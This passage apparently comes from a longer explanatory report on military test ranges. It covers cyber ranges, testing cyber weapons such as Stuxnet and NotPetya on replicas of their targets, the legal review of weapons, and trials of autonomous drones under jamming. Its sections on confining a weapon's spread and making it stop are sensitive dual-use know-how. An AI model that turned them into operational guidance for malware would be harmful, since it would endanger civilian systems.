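Cashman and colleagues describe an example of the mixture in practice, Cyber Yankee 2025, a National Guard exercise with more than 300 participants and about 1,500 virtual machines on the Pentagon's training range. Each of the four defending teams had about 200 machines. About a dozen were servers, network devices and emulated industrial controllers, and the rest were Windows workstations running software that imitated users to create background noise.

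### Connecting the system and measuring it

The next step is to connect the system under test. The National Cyber Range lets customers attach their own equipment as "black boxes" without renewing the range's security approval, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*. Wireless devices go into a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Testers could put a real drone in such a cage and send it forged commands. Hwang and Bush also want ranges to treat systems as black boxes and rely only on their documented connections, so that testers can swap one ground station for an older model and compare the two.

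If the drone exists only in a flight simulator, testers need a way to pass the results of a cyberattack to the simulator. In 2015 the usual method was "white carding", in which a person watches the cyber range and asks the simulator's staff to make the drone drift or go silent. In *Novel Architecture for Naval Cyber-Kinetic Training*, Hasan, Crane and RiCharde (2025) still described manual coordination as the norm in naval training. Their company has built a prototype that uses sensors on the range to detect events such as a service failure or a new malicious file, then selects a matching effect and sends it to the simulator. Several kinds of attack lead to the same effect, so some detail is lost.

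Testers then start the instruments and background traffic, wait for both to settle, start the system under test and feed it the planned inputs. Hwang and Bush give twelve design principles for this work, adapted from earlier ones by Varia and colleagues. Many are ways to save time, such as automating a run from start to finish, reusing components, and spending a week on preparation to save a few hours during the event. Adjustable fidelity, low instrument overhead, traceability and repeatability matter more when deciding whether to believe a result.

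Low overhead means that measuring the system doesn't noticeably change it. Suppose a monitor uses 0.2 milliseconds of processor time per reading. At one reading a second, it uses 0.02 per cent of the processor. To catch an operation that lasts a few milliseconds, it would have to take a reading every millisecond and use 20 per cent, which might slow down the ground station. To keep its own commands and data off the network under test, a range can give each machine a second network card connected to a separate network. But a red team that finds the second card will know it is on a range, and may use the card to move between machines.

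Instruments also have to survive the attack. If the red team overloads a server, a program recording processor use on that server may stop working just when its data is needed. A simple signal that the server sends at regular intervals is more useful, because testers can record when it stops. At Cyber Yankee, Cashman and colleagues tested a network sensor that relied on switches to send it copies of the traffic, and those copies repeatedly failed to arrive. They considered this useful experience, since real networks fail too, but they lost data, and testers can't repeat an outage that nobody planned.

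Traceability means that analysts can link every result to a time, a set of inputs and a configuration. Hwang and Bush point to the log kept by the person running the event, which ranges often neglect. That person decides when to restart a run, install a correction or ignore a false start. Without the log, analysts can't tell which data are valid.

Cyber range tests are hard to repeat exactly. Staff can save a complete copy of every virtual machine and restore it in minutes, so each run can begin from the same state with the same inputs. But participants remember earlier runs. Defenders who found the infected laptop on Monday will look there first on Tuesday, so testers need a new team or a new attack. Even without people, small differences in timing can change how the network behaves. A careful tester repeats the whole run several times and reports the spread of the results.

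### Wiping the range

After the run, the tools collect the data, check that the files are complete and store them with the specification. They must finish before the next step, which destroys everything else.

A reset between runs restores the network from a saved copy so that the same test can start again. Sanitisation comes after the last run and has to remove both the malicious software and the customer's secrets, so that the equipment can serve a different customer at a different level of secrecy. A virtual machine is easy to discard, but a physical computer also has firmware in its motherboard and network cards, where a skilled attacker can hide code, so a thorough wipe has to cover that too. The staff of the National Cyber Range say that their method works even after exposure to the most sophisticated unknown code, but outsiders would find this claim hard to check. Stopping malicious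 software from leaving the range during a test is a separate task.

The customer owns the collected data, and the range releases it only with the customer's consent. This protects programmes by keeping their weaknesses from enemies. It also prevents outsiders from comparing results across dozens of events to learn which range designs predicted real attacks well.

### Ten lessons, and four sites

What the range's staff can share is general advice. At a conference in March 2016, Peter Christensen's team at the National Cyber Range presented ten lessons:

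1. Start small and grow. Look for weaknesses together with the developers before staging a realistic attack.
2. Use testing as a design tool, early enough to change the requirements.
3. Hold a table-top exercise to choose which risks to test.
4. Focus on the mission, including the outside connections through which an attacker could reach the system.
5. Test with the military cyber teams who will defend the system. Programmes often rely on protection from another organisation that exists on paper but that nobody has verified.
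6. Offer testing as a service. Most customers want realistic networks and expert help, and don't need to borrow computers.
7. Bring together operators, software developers, network engineers and testers.
8. Employ testers who understand both attack and defence.
9. Reuse content and automate the checking and wiping.
10. Connect ranges to their users over secure networks, which makes a range's location irrelevant.

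The second lesson addresses the Pentagon programmes' habit of defining security requirements late and checking protections only just before operational testing, when changes are expensive. The team blamed this habit for much extra cost. The ninth lesson depends on a library of ready-made parts, including imitation mail servers, online shops and domain-name servers, which translate web names into addresses. A year later, the team widened the fifth lesson to include ordinary IT staff and incident responders. All ten lessons are based on experience rather than experiments.

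The Pentagon's later decisions fit poorly with the tenth lesson. The range began in Orlando, and the Pentagon has since added sites next to its main customers. Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Unveils New National Cyber Range to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity* (2023) lists four sites as of October 2023: Orlando for training, Charleston for ships and submarines, Patuxent River for aircraft and Eglin for the Air Force. Eglin, which also serves Space Force programmes, became fully operational in June 2026, according to DVIDS's *New cyber facility officially opens*. Networks can carry data between sites, but aircraft parts and the specialists who know them are harder to move.

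The four sites share a core design and set of tools and form the National Cyber Range Complex. FedScoop's *Army awards $2.4B National Cyber Range contract* reported that 14 companies would compete for orders under a contract of up to ten years. The Pentagon asked for $210.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the programme that includes the complex, up from $27.5 million in 2014, according to HigherGov's *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*. That money also pays for connecting other kinds of test site, so the cost of the cyber ranges alone is unclear. HigherGov mentions "numerous" cyber events a year but gives no count to compare with the 58 in 2016.

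### What cyber ranges still represent poorly

More money and machines won't by themselves make a range resemble a network that people have used for years. Ferguson, Tall and Olsen (2014), in *National Cyber Range Overview*, called realism in an isolated environment "a special challenge in cyberspace".

Cyber ranges do not fully reproduce ordinary users. Simulated users can open attachments and visit websites, but real ones also forward suspicious messages to colleagues to ask whether they are safe, share passwords to meet deadlines, or telephone the help desk and end up talking to the attacker. Simulated users may also generate very little traffic. The sensor at Cyber Yankee processed about 20 megabytes of recorded traffic an hour, or roughly 44 kilobits a second, which is less than a dial-up modem could carry. The sensor was in the exercise's development area and missed some traffic, so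 the defenders' networks may have been busier.

Range networks are built from templates, so they also lack the clutter that real networks accumulate. A ten-year-old office network has accounts of people who left, a forgotten server under a desk and a file called "passwords". Attackers exploit these things, and defenders waste time on them. The builders of Cyber Yankee left a few weaknesses on every machine for the red team to start from, but planted weaknesses differ from forgotten ones. Sanitisation makes the problem worse because it returns the range to a clean state after each event, so clutter never builds up. Builders could copy a real network, clutter included, if its owner agreed to hand over the staff's files.

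Cloud services are hard to reproduce on a range. Many organisations now keep their mail, documents and log-in systems in data centres that belong to Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Range staff can install a mail server, but they can't install a copy of Microsoft's cloud or connect an isolated range to the original. A stub that accepts every log-in lets the test run, but it leaves out the part of the network that many attackers would try first.

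No range can reproduce the scale of the internet. The older and still common form of internet address allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Suppose a self-spreading program tries addresses at random and 40,000 machines are vulnerable to it. It will need about 107,000 attempts on average to find the first one, which takes 18 minutes at 100 attempts a second. If a range packs the same 40,000 machines into a block of 65,536 addresses, the program will usually succeed after one or two attempts, and defenders will have no time to react. Builders can correct this by scattering the machines over the whole address space, since empty addresses need no hardware. It is much harder to imitate the congestion of a real outbreak, or the thousands of network operators who would respond in different ways, some of them days late.

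## Testing a cyber weapon on a copy of its target

Range builders can get a network's map, software versions and passwords from a cooperative owner. To test a cyber weapon, they have to copy an enemy's network from intelligence, such as a stolen diagram, a supplier's delivery list or a photograph of a control room. Hwang and Bush list an uncooperative network as one reason to use a cyber range.

Suppose the army decides to use a software attack to shut down the jammer that keeps disturbing the platoon's drone. Testers have to find out whether the software works on this jammer, whether it does anything elsewhere, and whether it stops.

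To learn whether the tool works, testers need a replica of the particular system it targets. The replica can be small, but it has to match the target closely. Testers can run the software of the jammer's control computer on a virtual machine, but if the tool is meant to overheat the transmitter, they also need a real transmitter.

To learn what the tool does outside its target, testers need a larger and more varied range. It should include near misses that the tool should leave alone, such as the same control computer running a town's water pumps, and systems that depend on the target. If the jammer's crew shares a mail server with a hospital, an attack on the server also affects the hospital. A damaged computer that sends false data can cause more trouble than one that stops working, because other computers may notice a lost connection but accept the false data. Testers therefore have to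 check both that neighbouring systems still run and that their results are correct.

A tool may be designed to stop on a set date, on command or when its job is done. To learn whether it does, testers need an isolated range that they can leave running or whose clocks they can set forward. Each way of stopping can fail, so testers should also try a wrong clock, a cut link to the operators and a computer restored from an infected backup.

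*The National Cyber Range* (Christensen, 2015) lists several uses for the range, including judging the effectiveness of cyber weapons, imitating targets, rehearsing missions and releasing self-spreading software. Cyber weapons are often more secret than the exercises that use them, so a copy of the target may need a higher level of security than the network around it.

### Five facts at 90 per cent

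A replica's accuracy depends on the intelligence used to build it. Suppose the attack on the jammer depends on five facts: the model of its control computer, the software version, the security program, how the computer connects to the transmitter, and whether the crew restarts it every morning. Analysts are 90 per cent confident of each fact, and their errors are independent. The chance that the replica matches the jammer on all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. A tool that needs an exact match may therefore work every time on the range and still have a 41 per cent chance of failing in the field.

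The result depends on the five facts being independent. If they all come from one diagram and are right or wrong together, the chance of a full match is 90 per cent. If no two errors occur together, it is 50 per cent. Analysts can narrow this interval by recording where each fact came from.

Better intelligence on each fact raises overall confidence only slowly. To be 90 per cent sure of all five, analysts would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each. Testers can gain more by building variants. If analysts are 90 per cent sure of each fact, there is a 33 per cent chance that exactly one of the five is wrong. If they also have a second guess for each, testers can build five more copies, each with one fact changed. A tool that works on all six copies covers up to 92 per cent of the possibilities, provided the second guesses are right. But the more variations a tool tolerates, the more systems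 other than the target it may damage, so testers also need to try it on more near misses.

### Stuxnet and its reported rehearsal

Stuxnet, the best-documented case, was a self-spreading program that sabotaged industrial equipment. Security companies began to analyse it in 2010. Its apparent target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separate uranium gas. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) identifies two attack routines. An early one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later, simpler one changed their speed.

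The account of a rehearsal relies on anonymous experts cited by The New York Times in January 2011. They said that Israel had tested the program at its Dimona nuclear complex over the previous two years. According to Reuters' summary of the article, *Israel tested worm linked to Iran atom woes*, they also said that Israel had spun centrifuges virtually identical to those at Natanz.

The code gives independent reasons to think that somebody built a replica. The security company Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) inferred that the attackers would have needed a "mirrored environment" with the same industrial hardware, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months. Langner argued that the replica must have included a working group of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because the same manipulations affect empty centrifuges quite differently. These inferences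 fit the newspaper's account, but nobody can tell from the code where the replica stood or who built it.

The effect on Natanz is also uncertain. *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011) repeated the newspaper's statement that the program had apparently shut down a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used international inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Iran had disconnected 1,804, about a fifth, which may be the shutdown the newspaper described. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but not a proven one. These centrifuges broke at rates of up to 10 per cent a year anyway, and the researchers could not confirm that the plant used the motor-control equipment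 that Stuxnet looked for.

The damage was confined because Stuxnet compared the equipment it found with a stored description of its target and attacked only if they matched. It could copy itself on other computers, but it left the machinery alone, and researchers know of no physical damage outside Natanz. Albright and colleagues suggested that the same check may have spared one section of the plant because its equipment came from other suppliers and did not match the description.

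### When the target changes after the test

Langner thought the pressure attack was so finely tuned that any change in the plant's configuration could have made it useless or crashed the program, alerting the Iranians. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. The attackers also had little time to test their final versions. Symantec found that the first recorded infection by each version came between 12 hours and 28 days after the developers built it. If the computers' clocks were right, the developers could hardly have repeated a full rehearsal in 12 hours, so they must have relied on tests of earlier versions.

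A patch between test and use can make the copy wrong, just as a mistaken fact about the target can. Suppose the jammer's owner has a 10 per cent chance each month of changing something the tool depends on. The chance that nothing has changed after six months is 0.9^6, or 53 per cent. If the copy had a 59 per cent chance of being right at the time of the test, the chance that it is still right six months later is 31 per cent. Updates often follow a schedule, so planners who know the schedule can improve on this estimate.

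Attackers can update the replica whenever the target changes and test the weapon again. They seem to have done something similar with Fast16, a sabotage program that falsified computer simulations of nuclear explosions and has parts dating from around 2005. Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) found that the program had separate alterations for up to ten versions of the simulation software, apparently because the attackers had followed their target's updates for years. They seem to have added one alteration for an older version after one for a newer version, possibly because the users went back to the old software when their results looked wrong. Attackers may therefore have to return a replica to an earlier version as well as update it.

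If testers cannot repeat the test, the safest design is a tool that checks its surroundings and does nothing when they differ from the copy. If the target has been patched, the attack then fails rather than having unpredictable effects. Testers can check this by patching the copy.

### Testing for unintended spread

Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz but did damage only there. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had recorded infected addresses in more than 155 countries. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

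Langner rejected the popular story that a programming error let Stuxnet escape. Stuxnet spread only within trusted networks and through USB sticks. Contractors at Natanz probably carried it on their laptops to their other clients, which had contractors and remote connections of their own. A perfect copy of the plant would not have revealed this route, because it depended on the contractors' work elsewhere.

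Testers can describe spread with one number, *R*, the average number of other computers that each infected computer infects. If *R* is below one, a single introduction leads on average to 1/(1 − *R*) infections in total, which is two if *R* is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. Small errors in *R* therefore change the expected total greatly when *R* is close to one. At one or above, the spread may continue until the program runs out of suitable computers. *R* depends as much on people's habits as on the program's code, so a range for testing spread needs simulated contractors, shared drives and several organisations that exchange files. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers, but it could still copy itself to other sticks, so a test on a handful of machines might have made this limit look more effective than it was.

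Stuxnet's ability to stop was limited too. Its versions were set to stop infecting new computers after certain dates, the last in June 2012. But according to Langner, the attackers had no way to disable its code on industrial controllers it had already infected. In August 2010 Iran cut the program's communication with its operators, who then could no longer change it. Cutting the link halfway through a range test would show what the program does afterward.

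### NotPetya

In June 2017 NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable, spread from Ukraine around the world. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* (February 2018) blamed the Russian military, called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and put the damage at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. In 2020 a grand jury indicted six Russians. The U.S. Department of Justice identified them as military intelligence officers in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) and said their malware attacks had cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion.

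NotPetya had no equivalent of Stuxnet's stored description of one plant. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported that the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and that, by the security firm ESET's estimate, 80 per cent of the damage fell on Ukraine. A weapon can therefore do most of its damage in the intended country and still do serious harm elsewhere. NotPetya would have looked successful on a replica of a Ukrainian office. A range that included a multinational company's branches in Ukraine and Denmark could have revealed the spread abroad, but there is no public evidence of how NotPetya's makers tested it, or that they wanted to confine it.

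### Can a cyber weapon be discriminating?

Some scholars argue that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. They say that users of a discriminating weapon must be able to direct it at chosen targets, and that it must do little harm to anyone else. The first condition can be tested on replicas of the target and on systems that closely resemble it, and the second on networks connected to the target. The scholars cite the attacks on Iran, on Sony and on internet connections in Estonia and Georgia, none of which did much damage beyond the intended victims. They also think Stuxnet's spread did little enough harm to meet the second condition.

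Symantec, by contrast, called the extra infections "collateral damage". Stuxnet did well if only broken machines and lost data count as damage, but badly if every infected computer that somebody had to investigate and clean also counts. Testing on a range cannot settle which measure is right, so testers should record both.

Critics also doubt that attackers can know enough about their targets. Rowe (2009), in *The Ethics of Cyberweapons in Warfare*, raised concerns about the weapons' unreliability, collateral damage and the difficulty of assessing the damage afterwards. The Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* argues that attackers never fully control a target system and usually understand only part of its design, so their manipulation may fail or have unintended consequences. This is a general form of the five-facts problem. It is a strong objection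 to confident promises about a particular attack, but a weaker one to weapons that do nothing unless the target matches the expected facts.

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a study of cyber operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that speed, intensity and control work against each other. Careful testing, for example, improves control but takes time, during which the target may change or its owner may discover the intrusion. Healey (2022) replied that the trilemma leaves out several key factors. The trilemma also constrains attackers less if they can prepare in peacetime, when they have more time for tests.

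Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, objected to grouping spying tools with attack tools. The distinction matters on a range because a spying tool, which is not meant to cause damage, may pass a test for damage and still spread widely.

Testers also cannot rule out reuse, because once a victim recovers a cyber weapon, others can study and adapt it. Albright and colleagues feared that hostile states might turn a modified Stuxnet against American power grids. Such states can learn how to do this even from a weapon that stops on schedule.

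### What legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to decide, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Its Law of War Manual treats a weapon as inherently indiscriminate if nobody could use it in accordance with distinction and proportionality. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets, and proportionality means that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

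Reviewers need evidence from the range that users can direct the tool at a military target. They also need a record of its effects on civilian systems and the conditions under which those effects stay limited. The protocol does not set a required number of runs or level of confidence. A test on one replica can show that a lawful use exists, but it provides little evidence about uses against other networks, so reviewers have to know which networks the range contained. Commanders must still judge each attack separately, using current intelligence.

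It is not always clear which tools need a legal review. *Easier Said than Done* (Brown and Metcalf, 2014), by two military lawyers who had advised American cyber commands, describes how hard it is to turn academic debates about cyber law into practical advice, including the debate over whether to call such capabilities weapons at all. Directive 3000.09, which requires tests against adaptive adversaries, excludes cyberspace capabilities, so an American programme can't rely on it to fill the gap. When developers revise a tool after the target's owner installs a patch, lawyers must also decide whether the old test results still apply to the new version.

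## Building a range for autonomous vehicles and weapons

An attack program behaves on a cyber range much as it would on the real network, because copied software works as well as the original. A town is much harder to copy. A drone searching the streets for a vehicle responds to wind, light, radio waves and passers-by, and testers can seldom get all of these in one place on one day, so they have to decide which to provide physically and which to simulate.

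### Choosing what to keep live

A sensible rule is to keep live whatever the test is about. If testers want to know whether the drone's camera can pick out a vehicle under a camouflage net, they need the real camera, a real net and real daylight, but a computer can simulate the jammer. If they want to know whether the drone's software copes with a lost radio link, they need the real software, but the vehicle can be a dot on a map. If they want to know whether soldiers act on the drone's reports, they need real soldiers, who may sit at a simulator.

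Danger and the number of participants needed also limit which parts of a test can be live. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017), in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, ask whether anyone would put a real student in a hang glider to check that an uncrewed aircraft avoids hang gliders. They add that a full test of the aircraft's decisions may need hundreds or thousands of other participants. The Department of Defense advises testers in its guidebook to start with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live parts as the system matures. Early failures then use up computer time instead of destroying aircraft.

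To join the three in one event, testers need a single map of everything, real and simulated. Live aircraft and simulators report their positions to a ground computer, which works out who can see, jam or hit whom and sends the results back. A simulator can draw a new enemy on its screen. Live aircraft are harder to include because a real camera can't see a simulated lorry, and it still shows a real lorry intact after a simulated missile has destroyed it.

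### CODE's simulated jammer

Engineers on DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments (CODE) programme worked around this. CODE developed software that lets teams of uncrewed aircraft find and engage moving targets with little human supervision while an enemy jams their radios and navigation. The programme's range network fed the software simulated jamming in flight.

The test aircraft was the RQ-23 TigerShark, a light propeller drone. Engineers added a computer to run the CODE software and installed the network's own program on it, between CODE and the rest of the aircraft. Position data, radio messages and flight commands passed through this program, which could alter or delete any of them.

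The jammer existed only on the ground computer's map. When an aircraft came too close to it, the program on board discarded each incoming radio message before the CODE software could process it. Once the aircraft had moved away, messages got through again.

Simulating the loss of satellite navigation took more work. The ground computer calculated how far the aircraft's estimate of its position would have drifted without satellites, and the onboard program added that error to the position data. For safety, the autopilot kept using the true satellite position, so it and the onboard program worked from different positions.

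Suppose drift has led the CODE software to place the aircraft 200 metres too far east. When the software detects a landmark 800 metres to the east, it records the landmark as 1,000 metres east of the aircraft's true position and orders the autopilot there. An autopilot with the same drift would arrive over the landmark, but one with the true position would overshoot by 200 metres. The network therefore subtracted the 200 metres from the order before passing it on, so the aircraft flew where a jammed aircraft would have flown.

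The network also had to deliver its effects more than 50 times a second, because late data would have led the software to act on outdated information. At 30 metres a second, an aircraft covers 60 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second but 15 metres in half a second. To keep up, the ground computer ran simple models of hundreds of participants and sent each aircraft only those near enough to affect it.

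For the next phase, the team planned to add simulated vehicles to the aircraft's detections. The network would insert them after the aircraft's recognition program had turned camera images into a list of targets, so nobody would have to generate convincing images in real time. But a simulated lorry inserted there can't test the recognition program. If the lorry is a decoy, the test designer has already decided whether the aircraft will misidentify it as a real one.

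Competing versions of CODE from two companies flew at China Lake, a Navy range in California, in April and May 2017. According to Scheidt and colleagues, who all worked on the programme, the network met its requirements, and one of the biggest difficulties was keeping firewall and port settings consistent. But the TigerShark's radio and satellite receiver were never exposed to interference. The network calculated what was jammed from little more than distance and transmitter power, whereas in a town a wall may shield a drone on one side of the street and not on the other. A real receiver may also lose its signal for a second at a time, or report a wrong position without warning. The flights tested what the software does once jamming has succeeded, but testers need a real jammer to learn whether it would succeed.

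### From foam aircraft to a fighter

Testers also have to choose a vehicle to carry the software. Early flights on the finished weapon risk an expensive machine, so the Department of Defense recommends using surrogates, starting with simple ones. The simplest is a foam remote-controlled hobby aircraft. Among the most advanced are the QF-16, a fighter converted into a remotely flown target, and the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft while a pilot on board stands ready to take over.

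| Stand-in | What testers can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model on a computer | Whether the software makes sound choices over thousands of runs | Real sensors, radios and weather |
| Foam hobby aircraft | Whether the software can steer something real, using real position data | The weapon's speed, range and load |
| Small drone such as the RQ-23A | Whether several aircraft can cooperate by radio on long flights | High speed and hard manoeuvres |
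| X-62A | Whether the software can handle a fighter's speed and forces | The weapon's own airframe and sensors |

The same software can move from foam aircraft up to fighters, as long as every aircraft accepts the same commands and returns data in the same form. The guidebook calls such common interfaces crucial. With them, a fault in the software's reasoning, such as two aircraft claiming the same target, will show up as readily on foam aircraft as on fighters, and testers can correct it on the foam aircraft at far lower cost. Instruments, test procedures and the team's experience carry over too.

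Success rates don't transfer so easily from foam aircraft to fighters, because fighters fly much faster. At a given bank angle, an aircraft's turning radius grows with the square of its speed. At a 45-degree bank, a foam aircraft flying at 15 metres a second turns with a radius of 23 metres, while a fighter at 250 metres a second needs about 6.4 kilometres. Two foam aircraft approaching head-on from 3 kilometres apart have 100 seconds before they meet, and two fighters have six. Software that takes two seconds to choose a manoeuvre would seem quick in the foam aircraft and dangerously slow in the fighters.

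The aircraft also looks different to an enemy at each rung. A foam model barely shows on radar, so testing it against real air defences would make the weapon look better than it is. The guidebook says a surrogate may not be realistic enough to support "universally meaningful test results". To reduce this problem, testers can write down before each step up which results they expect to hold, then repeat a few earlier runs on the new aircraft to check.

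### Making the surroundings hostile

Jamming is easy to produce but hard to get permission for. At one Camp Grayling event, testers used 17 emitters to imitate enemy threats, and companies could adjust their systems and try again, according to MeriTalk's *Army's Permissive Test Ranges Aim to Speed Industry Testing and Fielding*. Testers can also transmit fake satellite signals that make a receiver calculate a false position.

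Regulators worry about these transmissions because satellite signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. With a clear line of sight, a one-watt jammer 100 kilometres away produces a signal at an airliner more than a hundred times as strong as the satellites' signals. Receivers can reject this interference only up to a limit. American tests that disturb navigation or communications therefore need approval under the separate rules of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as Albon reported. The FCC says that people in the field have generally read the law as a ban on jamming, and that it has granted only a limited number of experimental licences for counter-drone work since the president's June 2025 orders on drones.

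The restrictions also affect ordinary units. Gen. Frank Donovan, head of US Southern Command, said that at one base his people must stop traffic and get special approval each time they fly a drone across a civilian road to the training area (Breaking Defense, 2026). CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* described counter-drone training in April 2026 that included no jamming.

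Testers who can't transmit can simulate the effect in software, as CODE did, or cut links in a controlled way. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes an Army method that repeatably blocks satellite and mobile-phone connections. Testers can also go abroad. The Army plans to test up to 15 counter-drone systems in spring 2027 in Morocco, where it says it will find open spectrum and uncongested airspace, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army to test up to 15 counter-drone systems in Morocco*.

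Moving to such a place makes dense radio traffic harder to reproduce, and range staff also try to keep signals apart. At Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, a spectrum manager told the U.S. Army that when two tests conflict, he changes the frequency, the time or the place. This lets staff recreate the same radio environment for a customer's next visit, but it removes the accidental interference that a drone would meet in a town. Testers can add transmitters that imitate phones and broadcasters, or play recorded signals into the drone's receiver in a laboratory, where no signal escapes.

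Copying an enemy's decoys and camouflage requires intelligence that is often secret. DOT&E wants ranges to own enough movable mock vehicles with the right shape, radar reflection, coatings, camouflage and decoys. When testers lack foreign equipment, they use their own. The Navy, for example, has tested torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones, so a torpedo that ignores them may still be fooled by foreign decoys.

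Range staff remove civilians before a test begins. For trials at Camp Grayling from 7 to 22 November 2026, the Michigan National Guard closed about 21,600 acres, including land where people hunt deer, according to Michigan Public's *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* (2026). The drones therefore flew where there were no bystanders, although telling bystanders from soldiers may be among a drone's hardest tasks in war. Testers can use dummies, which don't run away as people might, or simulated people, which a real camera can't see. Clutter is easier to reproduce, since testers can park old cars in a mock street and hang out washing, but the street will lack any clutter they didn't think to include.

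Testers can wait for the weather they need, move to another climate, or put the drone in a chamber that freezes or soaks it, though few chambers are large enough for the drone to carry out a search. The Army's open ranges include desert in Utah and Arizona and humid woodland in Mississippi, so the same drone can be tested in heat, dust and rain within a few weeks if its maker pays for the travel.

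Friendly forces can hinder a drone as well as help it, because their radios crowd the same frequencies and their jammers can disrupt friendly systems as well as enemy ones. They are also hard to book for tests. The Army, for example, has no fighter aircraft of its own for testing air defences, and the planes it used to borrow have moved elsewhere. CODE's engineers added virtual TigerSharks to the team, which ran the real CODE software and exchanged messages with the live aircraft. Virtual teammates make the same decisions as live ones, but their radios fail only if the simulation includes failures.

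### The test office's list and the Joint Simulation Environment

Each year DOT&E publishes a list of what the ranges lack. The newest, in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers the year to September 2025, before the Army opened its ranges to companies. DOT&E reports that American and enemy weapons now far outrange the airspace above the ranges, and asks for connected flight corridors. It also wants more and better jammers, aircraft that can stand in for modern enemy fighters, a moving target that represents a diesel-electric submarine, and instruments that record every radio signal present in a test. The previous year's list said that a lack of such instruments often made it impossible to find out why a system had failed.

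Most of these requests also appeared in the earlier list. According to that list, no American range had enough jammers of enough kinds, and the newest still includes a request for "a greater number and variety". There has been some progress. The Missile Defense Agency flew a hypersonic target in a test for the first time, Congress funded a replacement for one of the two ageing missile-tracking ships and part of the replacement for the other, and the Navy is fitting a better jammer to one of its target drones. The lists seldom give quantities, though, so readers can't tell how many more jammers a range needs.

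For modern air combat, the Pentagon's main substitute for a range is the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), where pilots sit in F-35, F-22 and enemy cockpits surrounded by nearly 360 degrees of projected scenery. The cockpits run aircraft software, according to NAVAIR's *Navy advances development of Air Force's new Joint Simulation Environment* (2024). The Navy built the JSE because the open-air ranges couldn't present enough modern threats to test the F-35. The JSE was late, and the Pentagon kept buying F-35s in the meantime. At one point the Pentagon planned to buy up to 152 per year before operational testing was complete, FLYING magazine reported, citing a GAO study.

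The F-35 eventually completed its operational testing in the JSE, and the services are now spending billions to expand the simulator from one site in Maryland to five, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*. Naval Aviation News (2026) reported that the Navy planned to add a radar plane, a jamming aircraft and another fighter by September 2026, and that F-35 pilots already use the JSE to practise with uncrewed aircraft. Much of the expansion is for training.

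DOT&E still wants the JSE to include advanced cyber attacks and more aircraft, transmitters and weapons, enough to represent the first night of a war against a major power. A deeper problem is that enemies develop weapons faster than modellers can validate models of them. Recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E also calls data from mock air battles on open-air ranges essential to the JSE's fidelity, so cutting live tests to pay for simulation would make the simulation worse.

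Autonomous systems have no equivalent of the JSE. DOT&E first requested a synthetic range mainly for vessels, but its request now covers autonomous systems in general. People in the JSE can use common sense when a scene is imperfect, whereas a drone's recognition program may fail because a shadow is drawn slightly wrong. A synthetic range for drones would have to get such details right, so it may be harder to build than the JSE.

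### Trials under jamming

Since 2025 the Pentagon has staged more of its drone trials on borrowed training ground, with soldiers operating the drones under jamming. One of the first took place near Fort Wainwright, Alaska, in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, wanted cheap long-range attack drones that could hit targets despite jamming. In *Jammed and confused*, Albon (2025) reports watching one company's drone repeatedly fail to find its target when jammed and then crash into a hill. A second company's drone flew past its target and caught fire on impact.

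Both improved over the four days, but neither did well under jamming. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, wouldn't say why, because the effects of software faults and jamming were hard to tell apart. Most of the companies were flying outside a laboratory for the first time. Testers can separate the causes by flying the same route several times with the jammer off and several times with it on. If a drone misses its target in both cases, the jammer isn't the main problem. A four-day event leaves little time for these repeated flights, especially if companies change their software overnight.

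Others copied particular attacks. In September 2025 American special forces at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida re-enacted Ukraine's "spiderweb" drone assault on Russia against defenders who had trained on new equipment for a week, according to Defense One (2026). Such an exercise can show what the defenders lack, but it prepares them for an attack that has already happened.

Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme with a budget of about $1 billion, runs the largest trials. It ranks makers in a series of "Gauntlets" and places orders by rank. In the second, at Fort Carson, Colorado, companies had to find and hit targets 15 kilometres away or at close quarters, and repeat part of each run in the dark. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* adds that drones faced jamming and live defensive fire in separate lanes. A good score for finding a target therefore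 doesn't show that the drone could have found it while jammed.

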